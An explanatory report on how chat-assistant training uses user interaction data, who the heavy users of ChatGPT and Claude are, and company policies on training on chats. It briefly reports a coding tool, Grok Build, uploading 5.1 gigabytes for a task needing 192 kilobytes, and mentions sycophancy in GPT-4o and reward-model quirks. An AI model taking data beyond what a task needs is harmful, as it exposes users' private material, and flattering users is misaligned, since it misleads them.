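# How user interaction data shapes successive AI models, and whose perspectives they encode

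## How chat assistants are trained and where user data enters

An AI chat assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that replies to typed requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a statistical model of text whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings (parameters) that are adjusted during training. Companies release successive versions of these models. Each released version is a model generation, including updates made by further training the same underlying model. The GPT-4o model behind ChatGPT had five major updates of this kind in about a year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

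The company that runs a chat assistant records users' prompts, the assistant's replies, follow-up messages, ratings, reactions, and whether users continue the conversation or return later. Companies train later models partly on these records, which are called user interaction data. If the heaviest users have more money, schooling or internet access than other people, each new model might fit them slightly better than the last and sound slightly more like them. Whether this happens depends a good deal on how the models are trained.

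### From text predictor to assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The text portion of the training data for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, exceeded 10 trillion tokens, in many languages but with "strong English coverage", according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

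A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given and has no particular tendency to answer questions. The prompt "My neighbours have invited me to dinner. What should I bring?" looks like the start of a forum post, so a likely continuation is more of the post, such as "We've only met them twice and I don't want to overdo it." In a real example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base was prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages of training, gave the name and the dates in office and stopped.

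Those later stages are post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers assemble prompts with example answers and train the model to predict the answers token by token, much as in pretraining. For the dinner prompt, the example answer might be "A bottle of wine or some flowers is a safe choice." After training on enough such pairs, the model answers questions. It also learns assumptions contained in the examples, such as that dinner hosts drink alcohol, which is false in some households. People used to write most of these examples, but Lambert reports that stronger models now produce better ones than most human writers can at scale.

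For many requests, nobody can write down the correct answer, but people can fairly easily say which of two answers they prefer. The developers have the model produce two replies to the dinner prompt, one recommending wine and the other suggesting sweets or fruit unless the guest knows that the hosts drink. An annotator, a person paid to write, compare or rate answers under a company's guidelines, picks the better one. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes engaging such workers through data work platforms. Each choice is an item of preference data. The developers use a large number of these choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score predicting how people would judge that answer. Because annotators choose only between the replies they are shown, they can't teach the reward model about sweets if both replies recommend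 wine.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The assistant writes a batch of answers to the dinner prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure changes the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The process repeats over many prompts. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards particular wordings, but reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well, including quirks that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly. In practice a company combines several signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers, and notes that their relative weights shape the result. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check answers without relying on anyone's taste. The choice of judges matters most for prompts like the dinner one, which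 have no single correct answer.

Post-training can take far less computing than pretraining. Lambert puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at 147,000 hours of graphics-processor time, against 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. Post-training can still change a model a lot. The Allen Institute for AI raised the average benchmark score of its small OLMoE model from 35 to 48, mainly by redoing the post-training. A company can therefore release a noticeably different assistant without repeating pretraining, and can use recent user data to do it.

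### Where user data can enter

The
simplest user data to reuse is the prompt. Reinforcement learning needs prompts to practise on, and a company can take them from its logs, discard the old replies and have the new model try again. Lambert points out that the prompts used in post-training determine which topics the model trains on. Users whose prompts are reused therefore have some influence over what the model practises, but not over what counts as a good answer. Real prompts are attractive because they vary widely. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, drew 500 examples from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, and measured how far apart they were in content. The average distance was 0.865, only slightly higher than the 0.848 for the more varied of two standard sets of annotator data. The other set averaged 0.751.

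Developers can train a model to imitate whole conversations, but an older model wrote half of each one, so the new model would also learn the older model's faults. To avoid this, developers filter or rewrite the replies. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that uses the user's next message as hindsight. If the user answered the wine suggestion with "They don't drink," the model recalculates, with that message in view, which tokens are likely at each point in its earlier reply. Training then moves the model towards the tokens that became more likely.

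Users' judgements can also train a reward model or serve directly as a reward. Explicit feedback is given on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a written complaint. Implicit feedback is inferred by the developer from behaviour, such as rephrasing the question, correcting the answer or continuing the chat. The distinction is not always clear. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) counts everything evaluative in a follow-up message as implicit, including typed praise. It divides negative feedback into rephrasing, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it (for example, "They don't drink"), and asking for something that was missing.

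Most of the feedback users volunteer in conversation expresses dissatisfaction. When Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the user messages in WildChat, 26.5% were renewed attempts that carried some feedback and 1.25% were praise. Liu and colleagues noticed that users tend to praise a model for going along with an improper request, which makes praise a doubtful guide. In their experiments, using the content of complaints to improve answers helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Inferred judgements can also be wrong, since someone who stops typing after the wine suggestion may be satisfied or may have given up.

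Finally, users help decide which version a company releases. In an A/B test before launch, the company gives a candidate model to a small share of its users and compares their ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers, and their patterns of use with those for the current model. The test doesn't change the model's parameters, but if the users share a leaning, a series of such tests can steer the product toward it even when the company doesn't train on conversations. Companies can also use logged prompts in testing. OpenAI, for example, checked the safety of GPT-6 Astra partly on difficult requests drawn from real use.

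Outsiders can rarely tell which of these routes a given company takes. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, European Union rules require providers to publish a summary of their training data, using a template in which they state whether the data included user interactions. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI answers "No" for interactions with that model and "Yes" for interactions with its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. The form has no field for the stage of training at which the data was used. In AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), most of the 38 summaries graded received a C for transparency and lower marks for usefulness. Companies also train on web text, annotators' choices and a growing amount of material written by other models, and they do not publish the proportions.

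### The data flywheel

The data flywheel is a loop in which use produces data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more use. The idea is older than chat assistants. Agrawal (2011), in *Data Externality*, described a "virtuous cycle" in web search, in which people type queries and click on results, the search engine uses the logs to improve its results, and people search more. A ranking algorithm learns from examples that each contain a query, a document and a label for how relevant the document is. Human labellers are slow, expensive and often unsure what the searcher wanted. For example, "wink" could mean a statistics package or an emoticon. The search engine can derive labels from clicks instead. It uses its logs to estimate how many users prefer one document to another for the same query, and an algorithm converts those preferences into labels. Preference data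 for assistants works on much the same principle.

Recommendation systems, which suggest products or films, run on the same loop. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes revenue in its account of them, in which better suggestions attract customers, whose spending pays for better technology. By 2024 commentators had applied the argument to chat. In an opinion piece, *The race for human-AI interaction usage data is on*, the start-up founder Van Hautte (2024) predicted that firms with chat data would pull ahead, but admitted that no company had yet exploited the loop effectively. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) has since applied the "flywheel" name to a working system, whose developers deploy each version, log millions of interactions and select from them for the next round of training. Some engineers instead use "data flywheel" for a model that generates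 its own training material without users, as in the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025).

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine that held its algorithm fixed and varied only the amount of user data. Human assessors rated the results. More data substantially improved results for rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic, but hardly improved them for popular ones. The experiment cannot show whether chat assistants behave similarly, but if they do, extra data would most help people whose requests rarely appear in the logs.

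A feedback loop can improve a product without changing whose views it reflects. When users' corrections remove a false date from an answer, all users benefit. If most of the people rating the dinner answer drink alcohol and the assistant learns to recommend wine, the average rating also rises, but some users get worse advice. An A/B test that reports only the average rating cannot distinguish these cases.

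Agrawal has a search example that brings out the arithmetic. Some people who type "trimmers" want a hedge trimmer and some a beard trimmer. The engine picks a set S of k results to maximise

P(S|q) = Σ_c P(c|q) · [1 − Π_{d∈S} (1 − V(d|q,c))]

where P(c|q) is the share of people typing query q who have meaning c in mind, and V(d|q,c) is the chance that document d satisfies one of them. The bracket is the chance that at least one result does. Suppose 70 in 100 want the hedge trimmer. With two results the engine can satisfy everybody. With one, the best choice is the hedge trimmer, and the other 30 get nothing. An assistant is closer to the one-result case: its reply can mention both wine and sweets, but it has one tone and one set of starting assumptions. Agrawal also recalls, in a footnote, a daughter whose height and weight always fell far below the growth chart, and the doctors' reassurance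 that the chart came from Caucasian children. More records of the same children would have made that chart more precise and no more use to the family.

### The claim as a chain of links

An advantaged group, in what follows, is one with more income, education, internet access or language coverage than others. Representational bias is a systematic gap between the views or language a model expresses and those of the people it is compared with, larger for some groups than for others. The claim that user data compounds the perspectives of advantaged groups joins five statements:

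1. Advantaged groups use AI assistants more than other people do.
2. Their conversations and reactions reach training.
3. Training follows that data, so the model moves towards what these users ask for and approve of.
4. The resulting model serves them better, or sounds more like them.
5. They then use it more, or other people use it less, and the gap is wider in the next round.

Any step in this chain can fail. Use may even out as access gets cheaper. The heaviest users may be the ones who refuse to let companies train on their conversations. A company may take only topics from users and rely on annotators and written rules to judge the answers. The improvements may benefit everyone. People whom the assistant serves badly may keep using it and complain, which would give developers the corrections they lack.

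Compounding is also a stronger claim than bias. Let d_t be the gap between two groups in how well generation t fits them, on whatever measure a study uses. A crude model of the loop is

d_{t+1} = a·d_t + b

where b is the slant that each generation picks up from elsewhere, such as web text or annotators, and a is the fraction of the old gap that returns through user data. If b is 2 and a is 0.5, a gap that starts at zero goes to 2, 3, 3.5 and so on towards 4: the loop doubles the slant and then stalls. Only if a is 1 or more does the gap keep growing. A test of a single model gives one value of d and leaves a unknown, so evidence of compounding has to come from the same measure applied to several generations, with some way of separating the users' part from everything else that changed between releases.

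## Who uses AI assistants and who sends most of the messages

The first claim in that chain is that advantaged groups use AI assistants more than others. Only the companies have the full logs, so most of the evidence comes from summaries they choose to publish, each covering one company's product.

### ChatGPT's users

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) studied OpenAI's records from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to mid-2025. Six of the seven authors held positions at OpenAI. By July 2025, about 700 million people, roughly a tenth of the world's adults, were sending 18 billion messages a week. Software removed personal details from the messages, and language models then sorted them into categories without anyone on the research team reading them.

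OpenAI does not collect users' gender, so the researchers inferred it from first names. They looked up the names of more than 1.1 million users in the World Gender Name Dictionary, US Social Security records, and lists of Brazilian and Latin American names. They excluded missing names, ambiguous names, and names on which the lists disagreed. In the first few months after launch, about 80% of the remaining active users had typically masculine names. Typically feminine names made up 37% in January 2024 and 52% in July 2025, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*.

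The method can classify only names that are on the lists. If the unclassified names belong mostly to people in countries where men dominate use, the worldwide figure overstates the share of women. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that use was most concentrated among people with masculine names in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali. Feminine names had the largest lead in Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia. The report excludes any country where at least half the names could not be classified. In India, one of ChatGPT's largest markets, OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* found that a gender gap remained but was starting to narrow.

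Only some users in the study reported their age. Among those who did, people aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of the messages, excluding anyone who reported being under 18. India's users are younger still, with people aged 18 to 34 sending around 80% of consumer messages, according to Rediff's *India's Use Of ChatGPT 4 Times Global Average* (2026). OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of messages from people over 35 rose in almost every country in the year to mid-2026, and by more than ten percentage points in France and Czechia. But under-35s still sent the largest share in the first quarter of 2026, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). Youth is not an advantage in the sense used here, and many students have little money. But because people under 26 send nearly half the messages, the log will contain relatively few questions from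 pensioners.

Education is harder to observe. An outside vendor matched about 130,000 users to publicly available records of their jobs and degrees, and gave the researchers only totals for groups of at least 100 people. Chatterji and colleagues warn that these users may not be typical. Work accounted for 37% of messages from people without a bachelor's degree, 46% from people with one and 48% from people with some graduate education. Adjusting for other characteristics roughly halved the differences. These figures don't measure what share of ChatGPT users have degrees. Earlier US population surveys cited in the study found that men, young people and people with degrees used generative AI more often than others.

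The study's message samples also leave out business and university accounts and anyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their chats. This is a flaw for most purposes, but it brings the samples closer to the population whose conversations could shape the next model.

### Claude and use per head

Anthropic publishes a regular series on the use of Claude, the Economic Index, which adjusts each country's use for its population. The Anthropic AI Usage Index (AUI) for country c is

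AUI_c = (c's share of Claude use) / (c's share of the working-age population)

Anthropic's index of Claude use is 1 for a country that uses Claude as much as its population would predict. In September 2025, the index was 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. *Tracking AI's role in the US and global economy*, which Anthropic published the same month, ranked India second in total use, behind the United States, which accounted for 21.6%. A country can therefore supply many conversations even if most of its people don't use Claude.

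The same report found that a 1% higher GDP per head was associated with a 0.7% higher index. If that relationship held across the whole range, a country twice as rich as another would use Claude about 1.6 times as much per head (2 to the power 0.7), and a country ten times as rich about five times as much. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) later described uneven adoption worldwide as "well-explained by GDP per capita".

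*What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) disputes this. It splits the countries into three income bands and fits a separate line to each. It also excludes the Seychelles, whose index was many times higher than that of any comparable country, plausibly because of traffic routed through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Among the 37 remaining middle-income countries, income explained only about 17% of the variation in use, and a 1% higher GDP per head was associated with a 0.44% higher index. Schooling, internet connections, language or a local preference for ChatGPT might matter more.

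This is a good reason not to predict a particular middle-income country's use from its GDP, but it is a weaker objection to the broader claim that rich countries use Claude more than poor ones. Incomes vary much less within an income band than across all countries, which weakens the correlation within each band even where the overall pattern is strong. The critic's other main objection is that Claude is only part of the market, so low Claude use need not mean low AI use. That is right, and it matters for economic forecasts, but this section is about whose conversations could train Claude, and those people are Claude's users.

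Anthropic found almost no change between August and November 2025 in how unevenly countries used Claude. A critic found that median growth over the same period was 26% in high-income countries, 22% in low-income ones and 14% in middle-income ones. By February 2026 the gap had widened slightly. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Learning curves* that the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45%. The 48% is not a share of conversations, because this measure compares rates of use and gives Singapore as much weight as India.

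Within the United States the gap has been closing. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every state uses Claude equally per head and approaches 1 as use concentrates in a few, fell from 0.37 to 0.32 between August and November 2025. Anthropic modelled the change with

ln AUI_{s,t} = α + β · ln AUI_{s,t−1}

where s is a state and t a quarter. This has the same form as the equation for the loop in the previous section, with β in place of a, though it concerns the amount of use and says nothing about how well the model suits anyone. The estimate for β was about 0.77, so roughly a quarter of the gap, measured in logarithms, disappeared in three months. At that pace a state with twice the expected use would be down to about 1.3 times after a year. Random error in the August figures would make convergence look faster than it was, and three months is a short time. With the February data, Anthropic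 lengthened its estimate of the time to near-equal use from 2–5 years to 5–9.

Claude's users also differ from the general population in occupation and probably in gender. For its June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) linked about 9,700 survey responses to records of how the respondents used Claude. Women made up 12% of this sample. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical jobs, which employ 4% of American workers. The survey went to a random sample of users, but people chose whether to answer, and Anthropic dropped those with fewer than five sessions, so the share of women among all Claude users may not be 12%. The figure for computing jobs is easier to trust, because those jobs account for a similar share of Claude use.

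### Adoption worldwide

Microsoft estimates the use of all generative AI products together from usage data sent back by its own software, adjusted for the devices and operating systems people have in each country. The estimates depend more on these adjustments where most people go online by phone. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the method for 147 economies in *Measuring AI Diffusion* and, like Anthropic, found that use correlates strongly with GDP. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

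By this measure, 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI in the first quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The United Arab Emirates led with 70.1%, and the United States came 21st with 31.3%. The table compares that report's figures for the Global North and Global South (broadly, the richer and poorer countries) with those in Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from the others.

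| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap (points) | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |

During 2025, adoption rose by 1.8 percentage points in the Global North and 1.0 in the Global South, which Microsoft described as nearly twice as fast growth in the North. Relative to its starting level, adoption grew by just under 8% in both, so the ratio between them did not change. In early 2026, adoption grew faster in the North by both measures.

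The averages also imply that the North has about a fifth of the world's working-age people and three in ten of its AI users. Most AI users therefore live in the South, even though Northerners are over-represented by about half. No single company's logs are representative of this population. OpenAI, for example, does not operate in China, Russia, Iran, Belarus, Cuba, North Korea or Venezuela.

Adoption depends on language as well as income. Countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, have lower adoption even after adjustment for GDP and internet access, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. Adoption grew most in South Korea, Thailand and Japan in early 2026, and Microsoft attributes the growth in Asia partly to models' improving command of Asian languages. This may be a case of better models attracting more users who speak languages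 other than English. However, the evidence is only that the models improved and adoption grew at the same time, and Microsoft does not separate the effect of language from that of other changes.

### How ChatGPT could broaden while Claude stayed uneven

ChatGPT's user base has become more female, somewhat older and more international, while Claude's use per person has stayed uneven across countries. The two trends are compatible, partly because the products attract different people, and a product that people use largely for software work will spread with the software industry. Tasks from computing and mathematical occupations made up 35% of conversations on Claude's website in February 2026. Programming made up only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in the study by Chatterji and colleagues, although the two companies classify tasks differently.

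The trends also concern different gaps, by gender, age and country. If more women and older people in rich countries start using ChatGPT, its user base broadens even if it gains no users in poor countries. OpenAI mostly reports growth rates and ranks for countries, which can suggest near-equal use when large gaps remain. It reported that by May 2025 adoption in the lowest-income countries was growing at more than four times the rate in the highest-income ones. Suppose that ChatGPT use doubles in a country where 2 in 100 people use it, and grows by a quarter in a country where 30 in 100 do. Use grows four times as fast in the first country, but the first gains 2 users per 100 people while the second gains 7.5.

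Ranks are an even poorer measure of the gap in use between countries, because a country can overtake several others with almost identical use while the leaders move further ahead. OpenAI reported that in the first quarter of 2026 the Dominican Republic climbed from 53rd to 44th in messages per head, Haiti from 91st to 82nd and Tanzania from 102nd to 96th. Japan and Austria were also among the ten fastest climbers. OpenAI nevertheless presented similar changes in rank in the second quarter under the heading "The adoption gap is closing".

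Poorer countries are catching up to some extent. If a product's user base grows by a larger percentage in poorer countries, the ratio of use per head between rich and poor countries must fall, even if the gap in percentage points widens. OpenAI found the fastest relative growth since July 2023 in countries that score lower on the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. That period includes ChatGPT's early expansion from very few users, whereas Anthropic's comparison covers three months when Claude was already established.

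National figures may also fail to show who the new users are. The gap in use between countries could close while the gap between classes remains. Fan and Nguyen (2026), two economists at the International Monetary Fund, used Anthropic's data up to February 2026 to estimate how much labour cost Claude saves in different occupations. They found that in developing economies, virtually all of these savings arise in a small professional group. Anthropic found that use for coursework is highest in the countries with the lowest GDP per head. Additional conversations from Nigeria might therefore come mainly from programmers and students, and a company might learn little from them about what a market trader in Kano would ask.

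### Heavy users and languages

If a company samples conversations at random, a person who has fifty of them is fifty times as likely to appear in any one draw as a person who has one, so counting users isn't enough to show whose conversations are likely to be sampled. For part of their analysis, Chatterji and colleagues drew one sample in which users appeared in proportion to how much they wrote and another in which each user contributed at most six messages. A company selecting training data must also choose between these methods, and the first gives heavy users more influence.

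The July 2025 totals average about 26 messages per user per week, which is consistent with many distributions. If a tenth of users sent 20 messages a day, for instance, they would send more than half of all messages, and everyone else would average fewer than two a day. The actual split matters a good deal for the claim about advantaged groups, but it can't be worked out from the average.

People who signed up for ChatGPT earlier have consistently sent more messages per active user than people who came later. The earliest users were mostly men, so the demographic mix of messages could change more slowly than the mix of users. OpenAI found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, though this analysis excluded people who sent nothing for 28 days after creating an account.

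Claude's longer-standing users also differ in what they write. According to Anthropic, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were 7 percentage points more likely than newer users to be using Claude for work, while newer users were more likely to ask for things like a haiku or ideas for party food. Each additional year since sign-up was associated with prompts that took almost one more year of schooling to understand. Longer-standing users also got better results. Anthropic points out that experience with Claude may not explain these differences, because early adopters may have been different from the start and people who gave up on Claude are missing from the comparison.

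The published figures on language also count users rather than messages. OpenAI reported that by June 2026 more than half of ChatGPT's active users wrote mainly in a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. OpenAI assigns each person the language in which they send the most messages. Among languages with at least a million active users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage increases in their share of users since July 2023. The comparison excludes languages with fewer users, however fast they are growing. Someone in Lagos or Manila who writes to ChatGPT in English counts as an English user, although their views and circumstances may have little in common with those of a user in Ohio.

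### The people behind the public logs

Researchers outside the companies cannot access these logs, so they rely on collections that anyone can download. The people in these collections are unusual, and Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) warns that such collections also lean towards casual use.

WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations described earlier, came from a chatbot that academics ran on OpenAI's models. Users got free access and agreed to have their chats published. The chatbot was on Hugging Face, a website where programmers share AI models, and WildChat's creators thought most users were probably developers or people close to the industry. They also suspected that anonymity had attracted people who wanted to have conversations they would avoid on a service that requires an account. Chatterji and colleagues checked their automatic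 classifiers against human judgements of WildChat conversations because they had ruled out reading conversations from ChatGPT itself.

LMSYS-Chat-1M, which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues released in 2023, contains a million conversations with 25 models, from about 210,000 IP addresses. The conversations came from a demonstration site for the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), where visitors type a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues described most of the users as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. Someone testing a model asks different things from someone who needs help with a tenancy agreement, and may well prefer different answers.

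Visitors' votes on Arena produce a well-known ranking of models, and companies can train on what those visitors write. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena showed large companies' closed models more often than open ones and withdrew fewer of them, so those companies collected more prompts and votes. The paper estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. Some companies also tested many versions privately before a release, including Meta, which tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

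To measure the effect of Arena data, the researchers trained the same model on mixtures containing different amounts of it and tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts taken from Arena. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons when trained without Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. Arena's operators disputed parts of the paper, including its account of how they treat open models, but the training result does not depend on that dispute. It is direct evidence that a model can learn the preferences of one self-selected crowd quite quickly. Because the test prompts came from the same crowd, the result does not show whether anyone else would find the answers better.

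## Which conversations companies may train on

Companies set their own rules for which conversations they may use to train later models, based mainly on the type of account and a setting that the user can change. Their help pages and privacy notices describe what they may do with a conversation, which could be much more than they actually do.

### The rules for personal accounts

OpenAI trains on conversations in personal ChatGPT accounts and on Codex tasks unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Opting out covers only new conversations. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats unless the user saves them as regular chats, though it may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Anthropic likewise does not train on Claude's incognito chats, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*.

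Google's Keep Activity setting controls both training on a user's Gemini chats and whether those chats are saved to their account history, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Microsoft has separate switches for typed and spoken conversations with its Copilot assistant. A consumer FAQ from xAI (2025), since renamed SpaceXAI, describes a switch labelled "Improve the model" for its Grok assistant. In July 2024, the social network X had a similar setting for Grok turned on for every user, and users of the phone app had to go to the website to turn it off, according to MacRumors' *X Training Grok AI On Tweets Without Notifying Users* (2024).

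Meta is the exception. It adds people's interactions with its AI features to its training data on a rolling basis, and its statement on that data mentions no way to refuse. In November 2024, only users in Brazil and Europe could refuse, though anyone could keep a conversation out of future training by deleting it (Axios, *Meta's AI feasts on user data*, 2024). In December 2025, Meta revised Facebook's privacy policy to cover prompts, replies and feedback to its AI (Naidu, *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, 2025). Meta keeps information for as long as it needs it, according to a policy quoted in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman et al., 2025).

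| Company | Default | How to refuse | How long it keeps chats | What a rating adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On | Data controls or privacy portal | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | The whole conversation, even after refusal |
| Anthropic | On | "Help Improve our AI models" switch | 5 years, or 30 days after refusal | The whole conversation, for up to 5 years |
| Google | On | Turn off Keep Activity | 18 months unless changed; 72 hours if off; up to 3 years if a person reviewed them | The last 24 hours of chats, even after refusal |
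| Meta | On | No general switch | As long as Meta needs them | Meta collects it with the chat |
| Microsoft | On, except in six countries | Separate switches for text and voice | 18 months | Ratings in aggregate; no stated rule after refusal |
| xAI | On for Grok on X in 2024 | "Improve the model" switch | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | The feedback, even after refusal |

Companies differ in which data a user's opt-out covers. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, when a Claude user turns training off, Anthropic also stops using that person's stored chats in future training runs, but the chats stay in any run that has already started. In an older version of its Copilot FAQ, Microsoft said that opting out covered past, present and future conversations, and it ruled out training on the contents of uploaded files. In the current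 version, Microsoft says that opting out covers only future conversations, and it includes uploaded files in the training data.

Users who refuse training can also lose features. Turning off Keep Activity in Gemini disconnects it from Google Workspace, so a person who wants Gemini to search their email has to accept training on their other chats or open a temporary chat each time. Microsoft does not train on conversations with people who never sign in, but xAI may, and some of them have no way to opt out if they are outside the EU and UK.

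How long a company keeps chats affects which years of use it can train on. The typical ChatGPT user of early 2023 was a man, and King and colleagues found that OpenAI keeps some chats indefinitely, so a model trained today could still learn from that period. The effect is probably small, because ChatGPT had far fewer users then. A company that keeps a chat also does not necessarily train on it. Anthropic began keeping data from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for 30 days for safety work, even for business customers whose agreements said it would retain nothing, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026).

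According to the same Axios report, the coding tool Grok Build uploaded 5.1 gigabytes in one test for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, and Elon Musk promised to delete all the user data that SpaceXAI had received up to that point. Deletion keeps the data out of later training runs but does not remove its influence from models already trained on it.

### What a thumbs-up gives away

In most of these products, rating a response also lets the company train on the surrounding conversation. When ChatGPT users click thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation even if they have opted out. Google collects the last 24 hours of chats when a user gives feedback, including any uploaded files and material from connected apps. Anthropic separates the feedback from the user's identity before using it and does not combine it with their other conversations.

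Among people who have refused training, those who often complain about bad answers therefore contribute more than those who never rate anything. The rule might even help people whom the assistant serves badly, if they click thumbs down more often than others. It also means that rated conversations can come from quite different people than ordinary ones do.

Safety review is another exception. When Anthropic's automatic filters flag a conversation, the company may use it to train the models that detect misuse, whatever the user's setting. Google has human reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether Gemini's replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better replies.

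### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Until 2025, Anthropic trained on Claude conversations only if the user had explicitly opted in. It announced new terms on 28 August 2025 in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Existing users saw a pop-up window with the new terms and a choice about training. They could postpone the choice until 8 October, after which they had to make it to keep using Claude. The deadline was originally 28 September, according to *Anthropic users face a new choice* (Loizos, 2025). The new terms applied only to new chats and old ones that the user resumed.

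New Claude users choose whether to allow training when they sign up, but the option is already switched on, according to Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI*. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded a move from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic's help page describes the same setting in terms of users who "choose to allow" training, which sounds like opt-in. The privacy policy in force since January 2026 still permits training unless the user opts out, according to a summary by ConductAtlas. In September 2026, ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* listed Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini as assistants that learn from users' chats by default or by permission.

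The change probably made the available conversations more typical of Claude's users. People who go into a menu to volunteer their chats are likely to be enthusiasts, whereas the new pool includes everyone who did not object. A default that is worse for privacy can therefore give a company a more representative sample, though a representative sample of Claude's users still includes a large share of programmers.

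### The study of 28 policy documents

King and colleagues presented their study at the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. They examined Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum. By some estimates, these companies together had nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. For each company, the researchers started from the main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to other policies and FAQs. They also opened a new account with each chatbot and collected the documents linked from sign-up and settings, which gave them 28 documents in all.

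The team read the documents by hand and labelled passages on topics such as training, retention and human review, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law. A second member checked each person's labels. The team chose not to use language models for this because they did not trust them to be accurate.

Their main finding was that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, including Anthropic, which changed its policy shortly before publication. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training. The researchers relied instead on a notice in its Nova chatbot that Amazon may use interactions to improve its AI models. The study is inconsistent about Google, listing an opt-out in the summary table but no clear route to one in the text. Google's current notice does include an opt-out, as turning off Keep Activity stops training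 on future chats unless the user sends feedback.

Companies often left important rules out of their main policies, and OpenAI spread its rules over six documents. Four of the six companies appeared to train on chats from children, though Google did so only for teenagers who had opted in. Microsoft excluded users under 18 from training, and Anthropic did not accept them as users. Only Microsoft described removing specific kinds of personal information from chats before training.

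The policies do not show how many conversations the companies select, and King told ABC News a year later that outsiders know very little about what data the companies remove before training.

### Accounts outside the pool

Most companies do not train on organisations' conversations by default. OpenAI excludes content from its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare products, and from its API, which other companies use to build its models into their own software. Anthropic excludes Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education and its API, including use through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. xAI excludes business customers. Microsoft excludes people who sign in with a work or school account, and people who use Copilot inside programs such as Word with a personal or family subscription. Google has separate terms for work and school accounts.

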